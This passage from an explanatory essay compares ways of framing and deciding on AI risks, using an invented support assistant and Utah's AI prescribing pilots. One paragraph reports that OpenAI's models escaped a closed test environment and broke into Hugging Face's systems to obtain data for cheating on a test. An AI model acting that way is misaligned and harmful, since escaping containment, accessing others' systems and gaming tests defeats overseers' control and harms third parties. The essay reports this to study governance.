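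OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Even a perfect measure of the model alone would not show how much society relies on it. Hacker and colleagues note that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure may be more dangerous to society than a huge model that few institutions rely on.

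### Four criteria, four levels and a test case

Hacker and colleagues base their own account on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. An assessor would ask how much of society the harm could reach, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it might be irreversible, and whether connections between systems could make it spread unpredictably. The assessor would then look for such harms at four levels.

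| Level | How the harm spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many products depend on it | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once |
| Several models | They have similar data or designs and fail together | Trading systems all sell during a panic |
| A model and a platform | The platform spreads what the model produces | The chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent, and users shared them on X |
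| A model and an institution | The institution acts on the model's output | A police force sends patrols wherever a model trained on biased records directs them |

Large-scale discrimination shows how the approaches differ. The DSA clearly covers it, because Article 34 names non-discrimination. Under the AI Act, the assessor must first show that the most advanced models make discrimination significantly worse. The evidence for this is mixed, since further training can reduce some explicit bias, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in some families of models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that discrimination qualifies anyway, largely because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The point about wider use is weak, because a cheap older model can also have an enormous number of users. The market condition is easier to meet, because biased hiring keeps people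 out of jobs they would do well.

Their own criteria don't require any comparison between models. Discrimination can affect a large share of a protected group. Someone who can't get a job may then be refused a flat or a loan, so the harm spreads from one part of life to another. Whole groups may lose political influence. Updating the model can't undo the years people spent out of work.

These criteria may be too easy to satisfy. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, false information and environmental damage, and find all three systemic. They also describe a case that probably wouldn't qualify, in which ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. This harmed him seriously, but the harm isn't systemic if such errors remain exceptional. Hacker and colleagues separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of who should have legal duties. A legislature could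 exempt small companies to save them paperwork without implying that small models are harmless.

That is a good answer for a legislature, but an assessor still has to decide how many criteria a harm must meet, and how fully. The support workers' $4 billion loss is large, and if young people stopped learning skills, that would be a further collective harm. But the loss isn't clearly irreversible, and nobody knows whether it would spread to other parts of the economy. Reporting the answer for each criterion would be more informative than a single "yes" or "no".

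### Harm without an accident or misuse

People who work on AI safety often divide risks into accidents, where a system does something unintended, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both categories focus on the last step in a long causal chain. They add a third category, structural risk, where a technology changes people's situation and so pushes even the careful and well-meaning towards harmful choices.

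Railways may have contributed to the First World War even though they worked as intended. European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country might then fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them, even if neither side used AI in the fighting.

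Incentives can also cause accidents that look ordinary. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

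The fall in support workers' pay fits this description well. Suppose two retailers would both prefer to keep their experienced staff. If only one automates, it can cut its prices and take $3 million of profit from the other, so each has a reason to automate whatever the other does. Once both have automated, neither has gained an advantage, and their support workers earn less. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) also classes worker displacement as structural, along with the domination of AI infrastructure by a few companies.

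An assessor looking for structural risk estimates how much workers would earn if this assistant didn't exist, and how much they would earn if no such assistant existed. If rivals would pick up 95% of the vendor's business, withdrawing the assistant would save workers only about $200 million of their $4 billion loss. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, compare this problem to selling a coal mine or an oil field, which lowers the seller's emissions but raises the buyer's. A rule that applied to every vendor could prevent much more of the loss than one vendor's withdrawal.

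But this reasoning gives every vendor an excuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. In the Uber case, competition explains why the engineers took the risk, but they still chose to switch off the brake, and their managers could have stopped them. An assessor can list the pressures and also name who made each decision. For the assistant, those named would include the vendor that chose to automate disputed bills and the retailers that cut pay.

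### Small disruptions and a breaking point

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

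A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Each month, small AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 3 units and repairs restore 2. The net loss of 1 unit a month is too small to seem like an emergency, but after five years the capacity is down to 40. A shock of 50 units, which the country could have absorbed at the start, would then overwhelm it.

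Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, hacking, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have already weakened governments and markets, though none of these problems would have destroyed civilisation by itself. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and markets crash. Disinformation has left people too distrustful to cooperate, so unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

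Assessors need to examine the condition of whatever the product affects, as well as the size of each new harm. Suppose the hypothetical assistant goes down for a day. At launch, the failure interrupts about 33,000 conversations, and retailers still have staff who can take the calls. A year later, it interrupts about 13 million, and many of those staff have left. The assistant might fail just as rarely as before, so an assessor who tested only its reliability could miss the difference.

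Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so even a severe breakdown might not be permanent. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted trade and daily life around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread globally, but trade and daily life largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

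Critics could also say that nobody can track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage, because recognising it helps people decide what to monitor, and she recommends simulations to test the idea. But she leaves setting the critical thresholds to later work. An assessor can therefore describe how the assistant weakens retailers' ability to cope, but can't yet say whether society as a whole is at 90 units or 45.

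### How people could gradually lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human control that could happen without a power-seeking AI or a sudden collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People also influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but many of these methods work better when the systems depend on the people using them.

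In the economy, companies need workers to make things and customers to buy them, and most customers get their money from work. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI can do nearly all jobs more cheaply, companies that keep people will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will then shrink as a share of output, and so will people's influence over what the economy produces. The change may begin before AI can do these jobs, since few people will spend years training for a job they expect to disappear.

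Current wages may not give much warning that automation will harm workers. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. An assessor who saw only the early rise could easily conclude that workers were safe.

Falling wages can also make the state less dependent on workers. Suppose a country produces $100 of output, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. If both incomes are taxed at 25%, workers pay $15 of the government's $25 in revenue, or 60%. AI then triples output to $300, but wages fall to $30. Workers now pay only $7.50 of the government's $75, or 10%. If the government gives them $50 and spends the other $25 on public services, as before, they have $72.50 after tax instead of $45. They are much richer, but more than two thirds of their income depends on a decision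 by a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this government to a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. AI could weaken other limits on governments. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have to worry about that. A ruler with obedient drones and automated surveillance would have less to fear from a protest.

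Until recently, only people could pass on ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread material themselves, so a harmful idea might no longer depend on its believers' survival. In an early example that did little damage, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a later model from another company could slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

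People also can't necessarily use one of these systems to repair another. Redistribution protects workers from a bad economy but leaves them more dependent on the state. Asking the state to protect culture from manipulation gives it more power over what citizens read. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising. In the mildest version of the scenario, people stay rich but lose influence over the future. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food, and humanity may die out.

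This framing would require an assessor to measure influence as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a narrower pathway, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen outside the AI system, through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

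### Would people let it happen?

The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from "companies and governments need people less" to "people can't stop what follows". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh on this point. He says that in their scenarios all the feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, history contains far more conflict, organised resistance and sudden reversals than that. People also decide whether to use what a new technology makes possible.

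People also react to what they expect. In a bank run, for example, customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. An assessor's forecast could also affect the outcome it predicts. If the assessor of the invented assistant predicted lower pay, fewer people might train for support work, and the resulting shortage could keep pay up for those who remained. Or a union might use the forecast to win a law requiring that people handle disputed bills.

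His criticism goes slightly too far. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues directly ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it. They answer that opposition becomes harder as people lose economic power, and that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. They also believe people can still intervene.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so a movement that forms while companies still depend on workers has a much better chance than one that forms afterwards. A vote counts in law even if the voter has no job, but the comparison with oil states doesn't settle how much that legal power is worth. Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of large oil earnings, but it was already one before it found the oil. Many of the countries adopting AI fastest are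 also established democracies, which is somewhat reassuring, but Norway's government never stopped needing workers, soldiers and civil servants.

A reasonable assessment would include people's reactions as branches of the pathway. The case for gradual disempowerment as a risk is strong enough to justify watching for a loss of human influence, but nobody has seen the whole sequence happen, and Kulveit and colleagues support the case mainly with theory and historical comparison.

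### Starting with the person harmed

Assessors can use human rights as a list of interests that governments have already agreed to protect, including privacy, equality, health, education and decent working conditions. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights explain how companies should respect these rights. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend applying these principles to AI and judging the severity of a harm by its scope (how many people it affects), scale (how grave it is) and remediability (how fully it can be put right).

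Gains for some people don't cancel out harm to others, according to Partnership on AI's guidelines. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's good works also don't offset its failure to respect someone's rights.

Dangerous answers may still take priority over lost pay. After a year they affect 4,000 customers a month, far fewer than the 400,000 workers, but they can cause injuries, such as burns, that a refund can't undo. Lost pay is easier to put right, and a fall from $40,000 to $30,000 may not violate anyone's rights. The assessor would look beyond the average for workers whose loss is more serious, such as a single parent who can no longer pay the rent and so loses an adequate standard of living. The assessor would also ask whether employers were using the assistant to discourage people from joining a union.

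Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that most discussion of AI risk wrongly treats risk as a property of the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on a test. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the incident but excluded governance from its scope. Domino and Weedon think these accounts leave the problem to technical experts and neglect the questions of who was responsible and what the people affected are owed.

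A company that can't set one person's loss against another's gain can still release a useful product, because the Guiding Principles don't require a product to harm no one. Under them, the company should deal with the most severe harms first and provide a remedy for any harm it has caused or contributed to. A loss of income is a human rights matter only when it threatens something that a right protects, which excludes most of the bakery's lost customers and probably the losses of many support workers.

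There is more disagreement about harms to society as a whole. Allison-Hope and colleagues think the DSA needlessly lists public debate and public health separately from rights, because an assessor can connect them to the right to vote and the right to health. Hacker and colleagues want assessors to look for collective harms that exceed the sum of individual ones. The separate list seems worth the extra paperwork because if fewer students learned difficult skills, for instance, it would be hard to identify a particular student whose rights had been violated.

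Allison-Hope and colleagues base their recommendations on professional experience, and four of the five authors worked at Google. They selected advice that experts often repeat. This is a sensible way to collect practical knowledge, but it doesn't test whether companies that follow the advice cause less harm.

### Risk as a threat to what people value

Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, defines risk more broadly, as a threat to something that people value now or hope to have in future. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), what people value can include beliefs as well as things. He uses the approach to look for "orphan risks", such as ethical problems, unintended consequences and failures of organisations. Lost pay can be called an orphan risk because the vendor, the retailer and the model's developer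 can each regard it as somebody else's problem.

An assessor would begin by asking each group what it has to lose. The vendor might mention its reputation, and a retailer might mention its regular customers. A support worker might mention her pay, but also her independence, her plans to buy a house, or her pride in being the person colleagues come to with the hardest bills. The assessor could then ask how the assistant threatens each of these. The assessment would include dignity and livelihood from the start, without anyone having to put a dollar value on them or find a legal right that covers them.

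The difficulty is that people value almost everything, including things they have no claim to. For example, a company with a monopoly values its monopoly, which a cheaper rival threatens. People can also value the same thing but disagree about the risk. When the Future of Life Institute interviewed Maynard, the host said that nearly everyone is glad somebody is trying to stop society from accidentally killing itself with technology, but that they disagree about who should do the work and how much to spend.

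Maynard's definition is therefore more useful for finding harms than for ranking them. Assessors can list the monopolist's loss beside the support worker's, noting who holds each value and who would gain from its loss. The people deciding on the release can then give the monopolist's loss very little weight, but they will have to do so openly.

### What each framing finds in the invented assistant

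| Framing | What the assessor examines | What it finds in the assistant | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk in the DSA | A very large platform or search engine | Effects on users' rights, if such a platform adopts the assistant | The assistant when ordinary retailers use it |
| Systemic risk in the AI Act | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities | Dangerous abilities of the model the assistant runs on | Bad battery advice and lost pay, which don't require an advanced model |
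| The four criteria of Hacker and colleagues | Models together with the platforms and institutions that use them | Unfair refund decisions repeated across many shops, and dependence on one supplier | Where to draw the line between a large harm and a systemic one |
| Structural risk | Incentives and competition | Retailers that cut pay because their rivals do | How much blame each company deserves |
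| Accumulative risk | Society's remaining ability to absorb shocks | 13 million conversations a day with too few people to take over | How close the breaking point is |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's influence over economies, states and cultures | Workers who become less necessary to employers and, eventually, to governments | Opposition that changes the outcome |
| Human rights | The people harmed, and whether anyone can put it right | Injured customers, and workers who can no longer afford a decent life | Moderate losses of pay, and harms with no identifiable victim |
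| Threats to value | What each group stands to lose | Lost pay, pride, independence and plans for the future | Which losses matter most |

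## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The assessor can give whoever decides whether to release, change or drop the hypothetical assistant a good estimate of one risk but only a poor estimate of another. The vendor can measure how often the assistant gives dangerous battery advice in test conversations, but the 15% chance that employers reorganise and pay falls by $10,000 is the product of three rough estimates. A decision rule that works well for battery advice may therefore work badly for pay.

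### Risk matrices and thresholds

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating that calls for a response, such as accepting a low risk or stopping work when the risk is high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that people use matrices in areas as different as highway construction and terrorism, although little research has tested whether they improve decisions.

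A matrix can rank risks wrongly. Suppose, for example, that the vendor calls a risk "likely" if it has more than a 50% chance of happening in a year, and "costly" if the loss would exceed $500,000. A risk that is both gets a high rating, a risk that is neither gets a low one, and the rest get medium.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of mistaken refunds | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
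| Leaked customer addresses | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| A long outage | 20% | $550,000 | Medium | $110,000 |

The leaked addresses have the largest expected loss but the lowest rating, because they fall below both cut-offs and the matrix doesn't account for how far below. A vendor with time to deal with only two of these risks would choose the wrong two if it relied on the ratings.

In this example, the more likely losses are also the smaller ones. Cox finds that a matrix can rank risks worse than a random ranking would when frequency and severity are related in this way. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains his proof. Many real risks follow this pattern, since small mistakes are much more common than deaths.

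Risk matrices can also underrate diffuse harm. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would arguably be rated medium and the second high. But the first loses more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. An assessor who rates the severity of each event separately will likewise underrate many small cuts in pay.

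If the vendor has decent estimates, it can sort the risks by expected loss and look separately at any that could bankrupt it. A matrix may still help start a discussion.

An acceptance threshold avoids the ranking problem because the assessor compares each risk with a fixed limit. The British nuclear limits mentioned earlier work this way. An operator whose risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

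This works only if the estimate is accurate enough to show which side of the limit the risk is on. Suppose the vendor refuses to release anything with more than a 10% chance of cutting support workers' pay by $10,000 through this pathway. If the assessor estimates 15%, the assistant fails. If she expects a law requiring human workers to handle disputed bills, her estimate drops to 2.5% and the assistant passes. The release therefore depends on her guess about what legislators will do.

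### Too early to know, too late to change

Deep uncertainty is common with AI. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, this is partly because a model's behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what it will do after release.

Waiting would produce better evidence, but it would also make the product harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

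At launch, the vendor of the invented assistant could withdraw it by phoning a few retailers, but it would have no evidence about pay. A year later, payroll records might show that pay had fallen, but by then many of the people who could take over from the assistant would have left. The dilemma is milder for battery advice, since the vendor can measure the errors early and send every retailer a corrected version at once. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

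### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is probably the best-known rule for acting without good probabilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which countries shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to the assistant, this rule would let a regulator limit its growth before anyone had proved that it lowers pay. But the rule doesn't specify how strict the limit should be, and judging whether a limit is cost-effective requires some of the estimates that nobody can make.

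The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. The vendor would have to show that the assistant is safe before releasing it. The vendor might be able to do this for battery advice, but could hardly prove that the assistant won't lower pay in a labour market it has yet to enter.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution rules out every option, including doing nothing, because they all carry some risk. Suppose human support workers give dangerous advice in 2 conversations out of 100,000, twice the assistant's rate. Keeping the assistant off the market would then harm more customers than releasing it. This is a good objection to applying strong precaution to everything, but strong precaution is easier to defend where only one option could do permanent damage, as with a drug that might cause birth defects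 when a safer one is available.

### A regret table

Other rules compare the options across several possible futures. Suppose the vendor can release the assistant now, release it in stages, or wait a year. The assessor imagines three futures but can't say how likely each one is. The scores in the table are invented, and each combines the gains and losses of everyone affected. An option's regret in each future is the gap between its score and the best score in that future.

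| Option | All goes well | The answers have a serious hidden fault | Pay falls sharply | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 (regret 0) | −200 (regret 210) | −100 (regret 50) | 210 |
| Release in stages | 70 (regret 30) | −20 (regret 30) | −70 (regret 20) | 30 |
| Wait a year | 30 (regret 70) | 10 (regret 0) | −50 (regret 0) | 70 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. It means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged release. A more cautious person might look only at the worst score for each option and choose to wait, since −50 is better than −70 or −200. Waiting still scores badly if pay falls, because rival products would push down wages in the meantime.

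The assessor can also check how much the missing probabilities matter. If the two bad futures are equally likely, the staged release has the highest expected score whenever the chance that all goes well is between about 38% and 78%. She may be unable to say whether that chance is 50% or 60%, but the staged release has the highest expected score in both cases.

A flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose the vendor adds a fourth option, selling the assistant only as a tool that drafts replies for human workers, and this scores −30, 5 and 30 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 130, too high for it to be chosen. But it is the best option if pay falls, which raises the largest regret of the staged release to 100 and that of waiting to 80. The choice therefore switches from the staged release to waiting.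 The assessor should try adding and removing plausible options before relying on the result.

Robust choice means looking for an option that does acceptably well in every future, even if it is rarely the best. If the vendor won't accept any score below −75, releasing now fails and the other two options pass. Raising the minimum to −60 leaves only waiting, so the result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed a fuller version called robust decision making. They test a plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change the plan to deal with them.

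All these rules need an estimate of how bad each future would be, and an assessor can often estimate the damage from a disaster without knowing its probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise wouldn't help with a future that nobody had imagined. For example, if an assessor never listed lower pay as a possible harm, the assessment would leave it out.

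### Resilience

A decision-maker can also try to limit the damage whatever happens. *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, written by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, recommends putting more effort into this. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes the approach as reducing people's vulnerability, limiting how far a harm can spread, and staying able to adapt as policymakers learn more, rather than focusing solely on predicting probabilities and impacts.

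For the invented assistant, a government could reduce vulnerability by helping support workers get other job offers before their next pay talks. It could limit the spread of a fault by discouraging a whole industry from depending on one model. Retailers could preserve their ability to adapt by keeping enough trained staff to take over if they had to withdraw the assistant. These measures would help in several futures, and none requires deciding whether the chance of lower pay is 15% or 2.5%. But they cost money, and a government that can't afford them all still needs some idea of which dangers are more likely.

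Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a more detailed scheme. They describe a chain in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can act on the first two steps by changing what a system can do or who can have it. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the remaining three:

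- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. To protect itself from criminals who use AI to write convincing fake emails, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find.
- Defence reduces the chance that the harmful use succeeds. The company can train employees to recognise the emails.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful to the thief.

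They argue that society will need adaptation more as AI gets cheaper, because controls on developers will become harder to enforce. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

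Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. An assessor could also apply it to the assistant.

| Type of measure | Dangerous battery advice | Lower pay |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Retailers send safety questions to a person | A law reserves disputed bills for people |
| Defend | Manufacturers send recall notices straight to customers, so that fewer act on bad advice | Union agreements protect pay when an employer moves tasks to AI |
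| Remedy | The vendor pays for medical care and damaged property | Workers receive wage insurance and retraining |

Past adaptation is only partly encouraging. In Britain, speed limits and road safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. But Bernardi and colleagues also note that it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Use of the hypothetical assistant, by contrast, grows 400-fold in a single year. They warn that some damage may be hard to repair later. A major disruption to the labour market could make society unstable, which would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation.

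### Who pays for resilience?

Relying on resilience can easily leave the people in danger to protect themselves. Customers learn to distrust the assistant and support workers retrain in their evenings, while the vendor changes nothing. A company may also have less reason to prevent harm when society is better at absorbing it.

Bernardi and colleagues partly answer this by presenting adaptation as a complement to changing AI systems and controlling access to them. Governments can also rank ways of reducing a risk from most to least preferred, using a hierarchy like the one described in BlueDot Narrated's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, an audio version of a guide for British policymakers. A ranking for the assistant could put correcting the product first and warning customers last.

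The people who need protection also don't have to pay for it. The scheme described earlier, which replaces $6,000 of each support worker's loss, would cost $2.4 billion a year. A levy of 50 cents on each of the 400 million conversations a month would raise that amount. It would take about half of the $5 billion a year that customers and shareholders gain in the earlier example, so most of them could still gain overall. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that compensation could even exceed a person's lost earnings, leaving them better off, at least financially.

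This answers the objection only if the levy becomes law. A vendor that cites "societal resilience" as a reason to release the assistant should be able to name the scheme that will pay the workers and say who funds it. Money also won't restore a worker's lost recognition, so resilience is a poor reason to stop looking for a less harmful version of the product.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets the vendor learn from real use while few people are exposed. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it for the most advanced AI systems, partly because it gives society time to adapt. The vendor has to decide how large each stage will be, what evidence it needs before starting the next one, and who can stop or reverse the release.

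Utah's prescribing pilot, which began in October 2026, is a recent example. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

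| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, after the system has issued them |

Reports differ on how often physicians check the later cases. ASCO AI in Oncology says physicians review stage two daily and a sample from stage three weekly. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, says they review stage two at least weekly and 10% of prescriptions each month in stage three. Physicians will also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation, which should help because these cases are more likely to contain serious errors than a random sample.

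To move to the next stage, the company must do more than enroll enough patients. Stage one must last at least four weeks and stage two at least eight. ABC News reports that the safety targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and that the state must also approve each move in writing. Setting these conditions in advance is sensible because a company with a growing waiting list might otherwise decide that 91% agreement was good enough.

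The 95% target may not be very demanding, since the company says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good result for the patient. Acne creams often take six weeks or more to work, so a prescription that a physician approves in stage one could turn out to be useless in stage two.

Stopping the pilot is more complicated than holding it at one stage. The state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lasts 12 months, so the permission expires unless the parties extend it. But both the company and the state must sign any change to the agreed safety protocol. The contract also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's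 outputs, so the patient does not bear all of the cost of a mistake.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that the people most worried about a system may not have the power to stop it. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). But the board could only recommend a suspension, because the AI office and the licensing division held the state's side of the agreement.

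State permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the pilot began.

Reversing the release of the invented assistant depends on staffing as much as on contracts. If a retailer dismisses its support workers during stage two, the vendor can still switch off the assistant, but nobody will be left to answer customers. Until the last stage is complete, the vendor could require retailers to keep enough support workers to take over from the assistant.

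### What a clean sample can show

Suppose physicians check 100 prescriptions and find no harmful ones. If the failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. A clean sample of 100 is therefore fairly good evidence against rates above 3%, but a rate of 1% or 2% remains quite plausible. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure leave rates up to about 3/n plausible.

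| Cases checked, with no failures | Failure rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | Up to about 3% |
| 500 | Up to about 0.6% |
| 10,000 | Up to about 3 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | Up to about 1 in 100,000 |

If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among 500. The agreement target has a similar weakness. If physicians would agree with a system only 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 when tested on one prescription for each of 100 patients.

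These limits may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes would be minor, but not for the assistant, which may soon have hundreds of millions of conversations a month. If 1 in 100,000 conversations included a harmful answer, a first stage of 100 conversations would have a 99.9% chance of showing no harm. The vendor would need to check about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about a month for 30 full-time reviewers.

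A sensible plan would start with a small release and expand it only as fast as the vendor can check the results. If the assistant gave dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 1,000, reviewers would expect about 10 cases in the first 10,000 conversations and could stop the release before it reached many customers. Reviewers could look for rarer faults in a later stage of 300,000 conversations. Automated checks would make this cheaper, but the vendor would first have to find out how many harmful answers the checks miss.

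The sample must also include enough of the people most at risk. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in the Doctronic pilot, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a problem with one class couldn't be missed because of hundreds of easy cases from another. If a tenth of the assistant's conversations are with customers writing in a second language, a random sample of 300,000 contains only about 30,000 of them. To test the risk to these customers as thoroughly as the average risk, the vendor would have to review ten times as many conversations or select more from these customers.

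### Why stages reveal little about pay

A reviewer can find a wrong answer in the conversation record, since it happens during the stage to someone using the product, but a fall in pay happens later and mostly to people who never use the assistant. An eight-week stage could easily end before any employer had held its yearly pay talks.

The effect would also be tiny at first, because the assistant's volume at launch is 1/400 of its volume a year later. If pay fell in proportion to use, each of the 400,000 support workers would lose $25 a year at launch instead of $10,000, which is too little to detect amid the ordinary variation in a $40,000 salary. But pay might not change at all until enough employers had adopted the assistant to change the going rate. In that case, even a perfect measurement from the first stage would be misleading.

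Checking a system's outputs also reveals little about how it affects the people who used to do the work. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which announces the renewal pilot, lists a lighter workload for clinicians as a possible benefit. That could make their jobs easier or let a clinic employ fewer of them, and a physician who checks prescriptions won't find out which.

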